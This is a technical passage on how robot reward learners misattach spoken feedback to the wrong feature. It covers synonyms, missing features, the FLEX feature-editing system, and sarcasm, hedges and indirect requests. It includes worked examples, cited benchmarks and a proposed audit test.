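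The synonym lists in the learner built by Sumers and colleagues are aliases of this kind. An earlier paper by Dumais describes a drawback of aliases in document search. One word often has several meanings, so a system also retrieves things the user didn't want. In a reward learner, "light" could be an alias for low weight, brightness or a gentle touch, and each extra alias creates another chance of marking the wrong feature.

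People are more consistent within a conversation. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, explains that speakers settle on a shared way of seeing an object and mark it by using the same term. A driver who calls a cone a "bollard" will probably keep doing so, and a learner that misreads the word once will keep misreading it. But asking the driver one question about the word could let the learner interpret all the later remarks correctly. The learner still shouldn't assume the driver will always use that word. In the Bell Labs group's text-editing data, people who described the same kind of edit twice used the same verb only 34% of the time, although they had no partner to settle on a term with.

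Language models have largely removed the need to write synonym lists, because their training text includes most of the words people use for ordinary objects. In QuickLAP's simulations, "construction zones" and "the cone" appear to have produced the same masks. Private names ("Bertha" for a favourite mug) and cryptic labels ("d_obj_3") remain difficult, since nothing in general English connects them to the feature.

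A larger vocabulary helps less when a remark is at a different level of generality from the learner's features. "Be gentler", for example, is not a synonym for any one feature. A larger vocabulary could even make missing features harder to notice. If the learner has no feature for potholes, a word list without "pothole" would find no match, but a language model can match the word to a feature for puddles.

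### Phrases that cover several features

For a robot carrying coffee, "be gentler" could mean moving more slowly, tilting the mug less or putting it down more softly. A cautious learner might mark all three, but in the regression model of Sumers and colleagues this still produces large weights. Scaling the target vector to sum to 1 gives f = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the model treats the sentiment as the average of the three weights. With the same starting values as before and a sentiment of 10, each weight rises to 9.43, almost as far as the 9.80 it would reach if the remark were about that feature alone. If the user cared only about tilt, the robot now also moves slowly. The variance of each weight is still 17.1, so later remarks can easily correct the error.

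The phrase "Move to the right lane", which caused trouble in QuickLAP's user study, describes an outcome. The driver may want that outcome because of a cone, a slower car or an upcoming exit, and the reason determines which reward weight the learner should change.

One remedy is to have the language model work out why the user said something before it chooses a setting. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, did this for people with paralysis, who can find it exhausting to compare long series of robot behaviours. Their system converts free-form feedback into three robot settings: movement speed, how often the robot notifies the user, and how far away it stays. The system has no reward weights, but choosing which setting a comment concerns is still a grounding problem.

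Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching items in a kitchen and commented in their own words, using between 4 and 226 words each. For each phase of the task, Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the comments and the user's background into categories from an occupational therapy framework, which separate, for example, a muscle weakness from a habit or a feature of the room. It then wrote a default for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason for each. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance by default but a large one when approaching the user's side, because the user is uncomfortable with it in their personal space. The system then turned these rules into a decision tree of yes/no questions for each setting. It repeated the process ten times, and GPT-5.1 picked the set of trees with the fewest structural faults.

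In pilot tests, going straight from comments to decision trees caused severe logical errors. That was why Shankar and colleagues added the clinical step, but they ran no formal comparison with and without it. They checked the finished system in several ways:

| Check | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three therapists rated the reasoning | Whether the rules followed from the user's words, and whether the clinical method was sound | All three ratings within one point of each other on 93.3% of items |
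| Two experts traced 42 rules | Whether the decision trees matched the rules | 42 of 42 matched |
| GPT-5.1 scored 360 deliberately damaged sets of trees | Whether it noticed structural faults | 96.94% accuracy |
| Users rated their own settings | Whether the result suited them | Most agreed that it did |
| The therapists rated the final settings | Safety and fit with the user's preferences | All three ratings within one point of each other on 90.0% of items |

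The score of 42 out of 42 covers only the steps after the language model decided what the user meant. If the model had attached a complaint about distance to speed, a tree that adjusted speed would still have passed. GPT-5.1 wouldn't have caught the mistake either, because it was instructed to ignore the clinical logic and score only the form of the trees. The therapists' percentages measure agreement between raters, which could be high even if all of them gave low scores. But the therapists raised only minor criticisms, such as mislabelled categories.

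That leaves the therapists' and users' judgements as the evidence that comments reached the right setting. Both groups judged a result that the system had already produced, and people can accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have given themselves. A stricter check would have compared the settings inferred from the comments with a questionnaire in which the same ten people chose a level for each setting in seven situations. Their choices would have come much closer to an intended-feature label. Shankar and colleagues did not make this comparison, partly because the comments yield general rules while the questionnaire yields values for specific situations. The questionnaire may also have made commenting easier for some participants, because the order of the methods varied and those who completed it first already knew which three settings the robot had.

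A fixed list also limits what the system can get right. Shankar and colleagues give one example comment as "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe." If that user wants the robot to approach from the right, none of the three settings can make it do so. The closest available response is to keep a larger distance on the left.

### Detecting that no feature explains the input

Before language models, Bobu and colleagues worked on a similar problem with physical corrections and demonstrations: how a robot can notice that a person cares about something missing from its features. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, summarise the approach. The robot estimates two things together, the weights and its confidence that its features can explain the person's behaviour at all. A standard way to write this resembles the model behind ASQ, but with a single β for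 the whole feature list:

P(choice | w, β) ∝ exp(β w·φ(choice)).

If the robot can't find any weights that make the person's behaviour likely, its estimate of β falls towards 0, the value at which the features don't predict the person's choices.

In an invented example, the coffee robot's only reward feature is its distance from the laptop, and it can take a near, a middle or a far route. The user keeps choosing the middle route because the mug stays level on it, but the robot doesn't measure tilt. The far route scores highest with a positive weight and the near route with a negative one, so no weight makes the middle route best.

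Suppose the robot considers two explanations equally likely. In the first, the user's choices depend strongly on distance from the laptop, in an unknown direction, and each step in the preferred direction makes a route e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. In the second, the user chooses at random (β = 0), so each route has a probability of one third. Under the laptop explanation, the middle route has a probability of only 1/(1 + e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12. If the user chooses that route once, the robot's probability for the laptop explanation falls from 0.50 to 0.26, and after three such choices it falls to 0.04. If the user instead chooses the far route three times, it rises to 0.90.

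According to Bobu and Peng, a robot with low confidence can discard the input, learn from it in proportion to the confidence, or stop and ask the person to teach it what is missing. With proportional learning, a correction that would have changed the laptop weight by 5 changes it by only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.04. This limits the error, but the robot still has no feature for tilt. The person could teach it one by giving a feature trace, which means guiding the arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak.

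Low confidence can have other causes. An inexperienced user who pushes the arm clumsily will also produce behaviour that no weights explain. Or a feature may be on the list but measured badly, in which case the robot needs more data about that feature rather than a new one.

The more dangerous failure is high confidence in the wrong explanation, which Bobu and Peng call feature confusion. If only the far route had been level, the user would have chosen it every time, and the robot would have become 90% confident that the choice was about the laptop. The robot can detect the mistake only when its existing features can't explain what the user does. The more features it has, the longer this may take, because some combination of weights will fit most individual inputs. Bobu and Peng therefore recommend collecting varied input, since eventually no single set of weights will fit all of it.

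A learner that combines speech with corrections has to account for uncertainty in both. Suppose a QuickLAP driver swerves around a pothole and comments on it. Potholes aren't among the system's six features, and the mask marks the puddle feature instead. Low confidence in the remark won't stop the update, because QuickLAP then relies on the steering. It will adjust the puddle feature's weight according to how the swerve changed that feature.

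### Editing the list of features

A language model can also repair the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives its system, FLEX, three ways to edit the features after each correction. FLEX doesn't first decide which edit the remark calls for. It tries all three in a fixed order, and each can leave the list unchanged:

- ADD asks the language model whether the existing features already cover the remark. If they do, the model answers "NO NEW FEATURE". If not, it proposes one, and a second request has it write the code that computes the feature.
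- GENERALIZE asks for the intent behind the remark, then checks whether any feature should cover a wider group of objects. This is the step that broadens a laptop feature to cover other electronics.
- MASK removes irrelevant features by asking about each one separately, which gave more consistent answers than one question about the whole list.

ADD comes first so that the other edits can also apply to the new feature, and MASK comes last so that it evaluates each feature in its final form.

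FLEX's prompts show some ways it could still choose wrongly. If a remark has several possible explanations, ADD tells the model to pick the single most likely object, so an ambiguous "Stay away" produces one guess and no clarifying question. GENERALIZE can use only properties listed for the objects in the scene. The laptop and phone share two of these, "electronic" and "metal", but choosing "metal" would also protect the cutlery.

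The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid, where a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous ground. Seven scenarios called for different combinations of edits. They scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (the worst possible route) to 1 (the best), and compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that lists everything and then removes what seems irrelevant, and one that asks the language model for a new list in a single step:

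| Edits needed | Add only | List all, then remove | Single step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

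All four methods used GPT-4o, so the gap between FLEX and the single-step method comes from how each divided the question. The single-step method did worst on the simplest task, adding one missing feature. A newer model might narrow the gap.

The researchers also ran each edit by itself 105 times and compared its output with the edit they expected. ADD was wrong in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If the errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one wrong edit. In the full system, some of these errors may do no harm, since MASK can remove a feature that ADD should not have proposed.

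These error rates approximate a misgrounding rate, but they come from seven prepared scenarios repeated with objects in different places, so they don't show how FLEX handles the variety of real remarks. The expected edits are also debatable. In the kitchen version, three scenarios start with the same features (the goal and the fridge) and the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." In one, the expected edit is to broaden the stove feature to all heat sources and keep the fridge feature. In another, it is to remove the fridge feature and keep the stove feature narrow. In the third, it is to broaden the stove feature and remove the fridge feature. Since the correction and starting features are the same in all three, something else in the scenario must determine the right edit.

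A second experiment used simulated robot arms carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball, with five corrections in a row. In the coffee version, the user first says "Go near the bowl", wrongly thinking the bowl matters, and the robot adds a feature for it. The user then asks the robot not to spill on the laptop. Later the bowl and laptop overlap, so the user has to tell the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene a phone lies beside the laptop, and the robot avoids both, so the user is satisfied. The robot has no feature for phones, but this becomes clear only when someone takes the laptop away. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

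Twelve people used FLEX and the first two alternatives in simulation. They watched the robot's current movement and the movement they had to teach, and typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and not changing things they hadn't asked it to change. The only significant difference between their ratings of FLEX and the method that lists everything was for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

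The questionnaire also asked participants which preferences they had been trying to teach. Their answers could have been used to check whether each edit targeted the intended feature, but the paper reports no such comparison. The researchers had also assigned all participants sensible preferences to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The paper acknowledges that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense and breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive.

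### Names, descriptions and "none of these"

Builders who can't let a language model rewrite the feature list can still change how they present it. Suppose a driver passes some roadworks and says "Leave more room for the workers." The learner has features for cones, puddles, other cars, speed and the lane, but none for people. The answers below are made up to illustrate the idea and don't come from a study:

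| What the language model sees | Its answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The name "cone_distance" and the other names | cone_distance | The cone weight rises. The car avoids cones on an empty road and still passes close to a worker who has no cones nearby. |
| "cone_distance: metres from the car to the nearest traffic cone; larger means farther away; does not measure people" and similar descriptions | cone_distance, with lower confidence | The cone weight rises by less, but still for the wrong reason. |
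| The same descriptions and the option "none of these" | None of these | No weight changes. The learner can ask the driver what it should measure, or report a missing feature. |

The description distinguishes cones from people, but it can't help much if the model treats a selection as required. A relevance mask of all zeros already means "none of these", but the prompt still has to state that this is an acceptable answer.

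Descriptions are also useful when the feature exists, because its name may not show whether its value rises or falls with the quantity it is named after. FLEX's prompts contain two example functions for the distance to a book. In the grid world, the value rises as the robot moves away, up to a limit. In the robot arm version, a function named "distance_to_book" returns a larger value as the arm gets closer, and zero outside a margin. This does no harm in FLEX, which learns the sign of each weight from demonstrations. In a system such as QuickLAP, where the language model proposes the change in weight, a model that relied on the name would change the weight in the wrong direction.

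A model offered "none of these" will sometimes choose it when the right feature is on the list. Suppose ten remarks in every 100 concern a feature missing from the list. Without the option, all ten change the wrong weight. If the model picks "none of these" for eight of them and for five of the other 90, only two of the ten change the wrong weight, but the learner has to ask 13 questions, five of them unnecessary. Whether the option is worth offering depends on how much harm a wrong weight does compared with the burden of answering a question.

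An auditor can measure both kinds of error without finding new speakers. The auditor runs labelled remarks about cones, such as "Steer clear of the cone", once with the full feature list and once with the cone feature removed. With the full list, the right answer is the cone feature, and every "none of these" is an unnecessary refusal. With the cone feature removed, the right answer is "none of these", and any other answer shows which feature the learner substitutes. Repeating the test for each feature shows which features tend to be assigned remarks about something else. If the learner assigns most of the cone remarks to the puddle feature when the cone feature is missing, the auditor should check past increases in the puddle weight.

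## Hedged, indirect and sarcastic wording

Even when a user's words match the learner's feature list, the user may not mean them literally. People complain by pretending to praise, soften a criticism until it sounds like a question, or state a fact and leave the listener to work out the request. A learner that takes such a remark literally can misground it by changing the weight of a feature the user didn't mean. It can also make a different kind of error, in which it picks the right feature but gives its weight the wrong sign.

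Suppose the coffee robot has features for speed, spilled coffee and distance from the laptop:

| Remark | What the user means | Literal reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely, coffee on my keyboard." | Spills are bad | Spills are good | Wrong sign |
| "Well, at least it was fast." | The rest of the trip was bad | Speed is good | Wrong feature |
| "Maybe a bit close?" | Keep well away from the laptop | Something may be slightly too close | Strength and object both unclear |
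| "I have a meeting at nine." | Go faster | A fact about the user's morning | Speed missed |

In the regression model of Sumers and colleagues, scoring the first remark's sentiment as 10 instead of −10 gives spills a weight of 9.80 instead of −9.80. A sarcasm detector that reverses the sentiment fully corrects this error, because the target vector was already right.

The same detector doesn't help with the second remark. A literal reading with a sentiment of 5 raises the weight on speed to 4.90 and leaves the weight on spills at 0. Reversing the sentiment would lower the weight on speed to −4.90. The robot would then move more slowly, although the user may have liked the speed, and it would still have learned nothing about spills. The complaint is about features the remark doesn't name, so the learner has to change the target vector.

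One remark can also cause both errors. If the learner takes "Lovely" as praise for the whole trip, it fills the target vector from the trajectory and rewards the spill, the speed and the route together.

### How a listener recognises irony

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, modelled how a listener can conclude that a speaker means the opposite of what they say. Their model belongs to the Rational Speech Act family, in which a listener infers what meaning would lead a speaker to choose their words. The speaker chooses those words by imagining a listener who takes them literally.

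Kao and Goodman's listener doesn't know which question the speaker is answering. Someone talking about the weather might be reporting what it is like, whether they feel good or bad about it (valence), or how strongly they feel (arousal). Let s be the state of the weather, A the speaker's feelings, u the utterance and q the question. The value of an utterance to the speaker is

U(u | s, A, q) = log(probability that a literal listener gives to the true answer to q after hearing u).

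The speaker chooses each utterance with a probability proportional to exp(λU), where λ measures how reliably they pick the best one. The listener then considers every question:

P(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) P(A | s) Σ_q P(q) P(u | s, A, q)

"Terrible" and "amazing" both signal strong feelings, so a speaker who only wants to show how strongly they feel can use either word. The listener can use the view from the window to work out whether the feeling is good or bad.

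The same calculation works for the keyboard. Suppose the user finds the result terrible, fine or lovely, and can use any of those three words. A terrible result always feels bad, a lovely one always feels good, and a fine one is equally likely to feel either way. Feelings are strong 90% of the time after a terrible or lovely result and 10% of the time after a fine one. With λ = 1 and the probabilities that Kao and Goodman fitted for the three questions (0.3 for state, 0.3 for valence and 0.4 for arousal), hearing "lovely" changes the learner's beliefs as follows:

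| Prior belief: terrible, fine, lovely | Belief after hearing "lovely" |
|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 88%, 8%, 4% |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 19%, 8%, 73% |

A learner recognises the sarcasm if it already expects people to hate spills. Otherwise, for example if it starts every weight at 0, it takes the praise literally. Common knowledge about spills can supply that expectation, but it will mislead the learner when a user has unusual preferences and the praise is sincere.

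Kao and Goodman tested the model with nine photographs of sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy weather. First, 49 people rated the weather in each photograph and the emotions it would cause. Another 59 people then judged what a speaker looking at the same view meant by "The weather is terrible" or a similar sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave "terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 for one of the sunny scenes and 0.15 for one of the bad-weather scenes. The correlations between each model's predictions and people's interpretations were:

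| Model | State of the weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal words only | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Scene only, ignoring the words | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Words and scene, valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Words and scene, valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The full model's correlations with people's answers were nearly as high as the noise in those answers allowed, although Kao and Goodman had tuned three of its parameters to the same data. Ignoring the words worked much better than taking them literally. A system that sends only a transcript to its sentiment tool therefore discards the most useful evidence of irony.

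Everyone in these experiments knew the speaker was talking about the weather, so the results concern sign errors, in which a positive remark is taken as negative or the reverse. The list of possible questions would have to include "How was the speed?" and "How was the whole trip?" to cover a remark like "At least it was fast". The equations allow this, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Why polite criticism is hard to read

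Politeness creates a different problem, because a speaker may choose mild words to spare someone's feelings. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, use the example of Bob, who asks Ann what she thought of his poem. In the simpler version of their model, Ann gives each possible remark w the value

U(w) = g ln P(s | w) + (1 − g) E[V | w] − C(w).

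The first term, informativeness, is how probable the true quality s seems to Bob after the remark. The second, kindness, is how good a poem the remark leads him to expect. C is the cost of a longer remark, and g is the weight Ann puts on informing him. Bob knows neither s nor g, so he must infer both. If Ann says "amazing", the poem may be excellent or she may just be being kind. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, since a speaker trying to be kind is unlikely to say it.

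The full model adds a third goal, to be seen as both honest and kind. This explains why people say "It wasn't terrible" about something bad. The phrase gives little information and modest comfort, but it shows that the speaker cares about being both honest and kind.

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what Ann would say about work that deserved between zero and three hearts if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They chose "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As predicted, they chose more negated phrases for bad work when Ann wanted to be both informative and kind. The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% for a version without the third goal. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work deserved zero hearts.

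A sentiment tool that reverses the score of a negated word would count "It wasn't terrible" as praise. If the speaker was being polite about a bad result, the reward weight gets the wrong sign. The experiment tested what speakers say, not how listeners interpret it, but *Talking with tact* tested an earlier version of the model on people's inferences about speakers.

Participants could comment only on the work as a whole, so the experiment couldn't produce a target error. Yoon and colleagues give examples of remarks that could. Someone might say "Some of the metaphors were tricky to understand" to criticise an entire poem tactfully, or praise one metaphor to avoid judging the rest. A learner that takes such remarks literally will change the weight on metaphors.

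"At least it was fast" works similarly. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the user liked the whole trip or liked only the speed. A user who liked everything might say this one time in 50, and a user who liked only the speed one time in five. After hearing the remark, the learner should be 91% sure that the user disliked something else. It still has to look at the trip to find out what, and the coffee on the keyboard is a likely cause.

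The hedges in "Maybe a bit close?" could express real doubt or just politeness. A learner that treats "maybe" as doubt will make a smaller update, much as QuickLAP does when its language model outputs low confidence. If the user was only being polite, that update is too small. Even if the learner correctly discounts the politeness, it is still unclear whether the mug was too close to the laptop or to the person.

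### Early evidence from a reward learner

The second learner built by Sumers and colleagues treats a remark with no detectable sentiment as praise, because teachers often wrote just "top left" or "pink circles" to mean that these were good. It gives such remarks a sentiment of 15, higher than the 13 scored by "The light-blue squares are high valued". With the usual starting values, a bare mention of pink circles raises their weight to 14.71, although no object in the game was worth more than 10.

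In that game, people mostly mentioned things they wanted the learner to collect. But a user who calls out "The laptop!" to a robot arm is probably warning it, and the same rule would reward the robot for being near the laptop.

The rule could also cause a target error with "I have a meeting at nine", an indirect request to hurry. Suppose the robot has just made a slow, steady trip, with a scaled target vector of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for steadiness. If the learner classifies the remark as evaluative, it treats the remark as praise for that trip. The weight on steadiness rises to 17.14 and the weight on speed to only 4.29, so the robot mainly learns to be steady.

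Another rule assumes that a teacher mentions the features that matter, so after each update the learner lowers the weights of features the remark didn't concern. This happens to be roughly right for "At least it was fast", since the weight on speed goes up and the others go down. But the learner would do the same after sincere praise for its speed.

Together, the two rules improved learning. When Sumers and colleagues trained the learners only on descriptive remarks, the normalized score was 58.2% with the rules and 40.6% without them. They did not test the rules separately, and they broke down the scores by form of feedback, not by whether the wording was hedged or sarcastic.

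Sumers and colleagues' neural network did poorly on negative descriptive remarks, probably because its training set was small (388 episodes) and such remarks were rare in it. They had balanced high-scoring and low-scoring games so that the network wouldn't predict that every reward was positive, but this did not balance the wording of the feedback. A network trained on ordinary feedback could do poorly on sarcasm for the same reason, since sarcasm is probably even rarer.

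Another risk is that the network loses word order, because it represents a phrase by averaging the vectors of its words. "Pink is good but blue is bad" and "blue is good but pink is bad" give it exactly the same input, so no amount of data would let it link the praise to the right feature.

### Language models and sarcasm

Modern systems use a language model to interpret feedback, but most sarcasm tests check only whether the model can tell that a speaker means the opposite of what they say. *Sarc7* (2025) sorts sarcasm into seven types and defines all of it as conveying the opposite of the literal meaning. A prompting method in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (2024) has the model find the surface sentiment, then the true intention, and look for a contradiction between them. This could detect the sarcasm in "Lovely, coffee on my keyboard",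 but the method has no step for identifying what the complaint is about.

Some multiple-choice questions can separate the two errors. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, show one from an existing test called PragMega, in which a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a student who did badly in an exam. The small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct gave these probabilities:

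| Interpretation | Probability | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| The student is smart. | 0.99 | Right topic, wrong sign |
| The pencils need to be sharpened. | 0.005 | Wrong topic |
| The entrance exam is unfair. | 0.003 | Wrong topic |
| The student is not very clever. | 0.002 | Correct |

The model almost never chose the wrong topic. This result comes from one question and a weak model, but anyone with the individual answers could count the two kinds of error separately instead of reporting a single accuracy.

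Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues extend the approach of Kao and Goodman. Instead of asking why a speaker might exaggerate or be ironic, their listener considers several rhetorical strategies r, such as literal speech, irony and hyperbole, and averages over them:

P(m | c, u) = Σ_r P(m | c, u, r) P(r | c, u)

Here m is the meaning and c is the context. Irony makes the opposite of the literal meaning possible. To interpret "At least it was fast", the model would need another strategy in which praise for one thing implies criticism of the rest.

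Better prompts also help. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that with ordinary prompts, GPT-4o did worse than people on PragMega's irony questions, but it matched them when the prompt explained a theory of how people convey implied meanings. The gains on indirect speech were smaller. Newer models may not need the explanation.

Detecting more sarcasm doesn't always improve a reward learner. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 remarks are sarcastic, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of sincere remarks. If the learner flips the sign of every flagged remark, it corrects 18 signs and reverses 49 that were already right. With the 2 sarcastic remarks the detector missed, the learner has 51 wrong signs, compared with 20 if it had taken everything literally. An auditor therefore needs the false-alarm rate on sincere feedback as well as the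 accuracy on sarcasm.

### Language models and indirect requests

Tests of indirect requests come closer to measuring whether a model finds the right target. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, showed eight models a picture and a remark and asked them to choose the speaker's intention from four options. Some wrong options repeated the literal meaning, while others fitted the picture but not the intention. The benchmark has 57 questions in Korean and 45 in English. Average accuracy in English depended on how strong the hint was:

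| Wording | Example | All eight models | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | "Can you open the window?" | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Even the two best models were wrong on 30% of mild hints such as "I have a meeting at nine". Overall, Gemini 3 scored 0.93 in English and GPT-5.2 scored 0.82, but the main comparison includes no human score. Many errors came from treating a request as a plain description, and a reward learner that did this would not mark any feature.

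The scores probably overstate how well the models used the scene. When Kim and colleagues paired each remark with a picture from another question, Gemini 3 still scored 0.80 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, so the models could often choose the right answer from the words and answer options alone. A robot would have to interpret a user's remark without a short list of well-written interpretations to choose from.

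*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps each question's wording fixed and changes the situation. In one example, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?" The best of the five interpretations is "Please close the window", but others include "You should put on a jacket" and an offer to turn on the heater. These interpretations involve different actions, so choosing between them resembles choosing a reward feature.

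On 400 difficult questions, people averaged 0.88 and the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 and GPT-5 0.62. The gap would be smaller on typical questions, because Arai and Ren chose this set partly for disagreement between models and people. They also kept only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which favours the human score. On the full set of 819 questions, GPT-4o reached 82%.

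The models often read too much into a remark. In one case, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People interpreted this as an offer of help, while a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A reward learner with this tendency could interpret sincere praise as sarcasm, or infer a hidden complaint from a comment that was only about speed.

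### Language models and hedges

Research on hedges mostly concerns how strong they are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises studies in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. Listeners also took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. If this applies to feedback, "That might spill" should suggest a higher probability of a spill beside a laptop than beside a sink.

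*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 language models on 11 expressions of probability. The models gave them higher probabilities than people typically do, and the difference was largest for "possible". A learner that relies on such a model may treat a user's tentative suggestion as more certain than the user intended. These results can help set the size of a weight change, but they don't show which weight to change. Also, feedback such as "a bit close" isn't a statement of probability.

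### A paired-wording test

No study appears to have measured how hedged, indirect or sarcastic wording changes which reward feature a learner chooses. An auditor could do this by keeping the intention and the scene fixed and changing only the wording. If the user wants the robot to stay farther from the laptop, the versions might be:

- Plain: "Stay farther away from the laptop."
- Hedged: "Maybe a bit close?"
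- Sarcastic: "Great, why not park the mug on the laptop?"

The auditor should give each speaker a preference about one feature, show them the robot's behaviour and ask them to express the preference in each style. A language model could write extra versions. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key human preferences in polite speech. Real speakers should still supply some of the remarks, because a learner built on a similar model may interpret the generated ones unusually well.

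For each remark, the auditor compares the chosen feature with the intended-feature label and records the sign of the weight change separately. These are invented results for 200 intentions:

| Wording | Right feature and sign | Right feature, wrong sign | Wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 184 | 2 | 14 |
| Hedged | 160 | 4 | 36 |
| Sarcastic | 120 | 56 | 24 |

Sarcasm causes twice as many errors as hedging here, but most of them are sign errors, and hedging causes more misgrounding. The builder should therefore handle sarcasm by improving how the learner reads sentiment, and hedging by giving the learner more context or letting it ask which object the user meant.

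Using the same intentions for every wording also makes the comparison more precise, because an intention that is hard to express affects all three versions. Suppose the learner chose the wrong feature for 28 intentions only when the wording was hedged, for 6 only when it was plain, and for 8 with both wordings. Hedging then raises the misgrounding rate by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 17.

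Some of the sarcastic remarks should name the feature the user is complaining about, and others, like "At least it was fast", should name a different one. Without the second kind, the test will mostly find sign errors. The auditor should also use the same opening words sincerely, such as "Lovely" after the coffee arrives safely, to catch learners that treat all such remarks as sarcastic.

Outside annotators should label the recordings and the transcripts separately, because a sarcastic tone of voice disappears when a system turns speech into text. If people understand the recording but not the transcript, the learner needs the audio.

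## What a wrong feature does to the learned reward and to behaviour

Feedback attached to the wrong feature causes harm only when the learner acts on the weight it changed. The harm depends on how long the wrong weight lasts and how often it leads to a worse choice. For a linear reward, an auditor can calculate both.

### How long one mistake lasts

Suppose the coffee robot has two features, its distance from the laptop and its distance from the table, and the user's true weights are (10, 0). The user says "It's good to keep well away from that", with a sentiment of ζ = 10, and means the laptop. The learner takes "that" to be the table. In the regression model of Sumers and colleagues, with the same starting values as before (weights of 0, variances of 25 and σ² = 0.5), the weights become (0, 9.80). Later remarks change them as follows, if the learner grounds those correctly:

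| Later remarks | Laptop weight | Table weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.80 |
| One in favour of distance from the laptop (ζ = 10) | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| Ten in favour of distance from the laptop | 9.98 | 9.80 |
| One neutral remark about the table (ζ = 0) | 0 | 4.95 |
| Nine neutral remarks about the table | 0 | 1.00 |

The table weight stays at 9.80 however often the user praises distance from the laptop. Neutral remarks about the table reduce it only slowly, because the learner averages them with the original mistake. After n neutral remarks, the weight is 20/(2.04 + 2n), or roughly 10/(n + 1).

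A user who doesn't care about the table has little reason to mention it once, let alone nine times. The learner also has to treat the remark as neutral, but Sumers and colleagues' second learner would count it as praise (ζ = 15) and raise the table weight from 9.80 to 12.38.

The weight on a wrong feature can grow large even when the misgrounding rate is low. Suppose the user makes 20 remarks about the laptop, and each has a 15% chance of being attached to the table feature instead. The chance that at least one is misattached is 96%, and one is enough to raise the table weight to 9.80. If the user never talks about the table, the learner has no other evidence about it, so the misgrounding rate affects how soon the error appears but hardly changes its size.

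### From a wrong weight to a wrong choice

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one:

regret = R(best available option) − R(option the learner chose),

where the true weights determine both rewards. Suppose route A goes around the laptop with the mug low, with features (0.9, 0.3), and route B passes over the laptop with the mug high, with features (0.2, 0.9). The misgrounded learner scores A at 2.94 and B at 8.82, so it takes B. The true rewards are 9 and 2, so the user loses 7 units.

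The loss depends on the options as well as the weights. Here are three scenes, with one learner that has heard only the misgrounded remark and another that has also heard one correct remark about the laptop:

| Route A | Route B | Weights (0, 9.80) | Weights (9.80, 9.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.2) | Takes A, loses 0 | Takes A, loses 0 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.9) | Takes B, loses 7 | Takes A, loses 0 |
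| (0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.9) | Takes B, loses 4 | Takes B, loses 4 |

In the first scene, the route that stays farther from the laptop also stays farther from the table, so even a learner whose reward depends only on distance from the table chooses the right route. The error shows up in behaviour only when the route farther from the laptop is not also the one farther from the table. The first learner's normalized weight error is 1.0 in all three scenes, so this error alone can't predict the regret.

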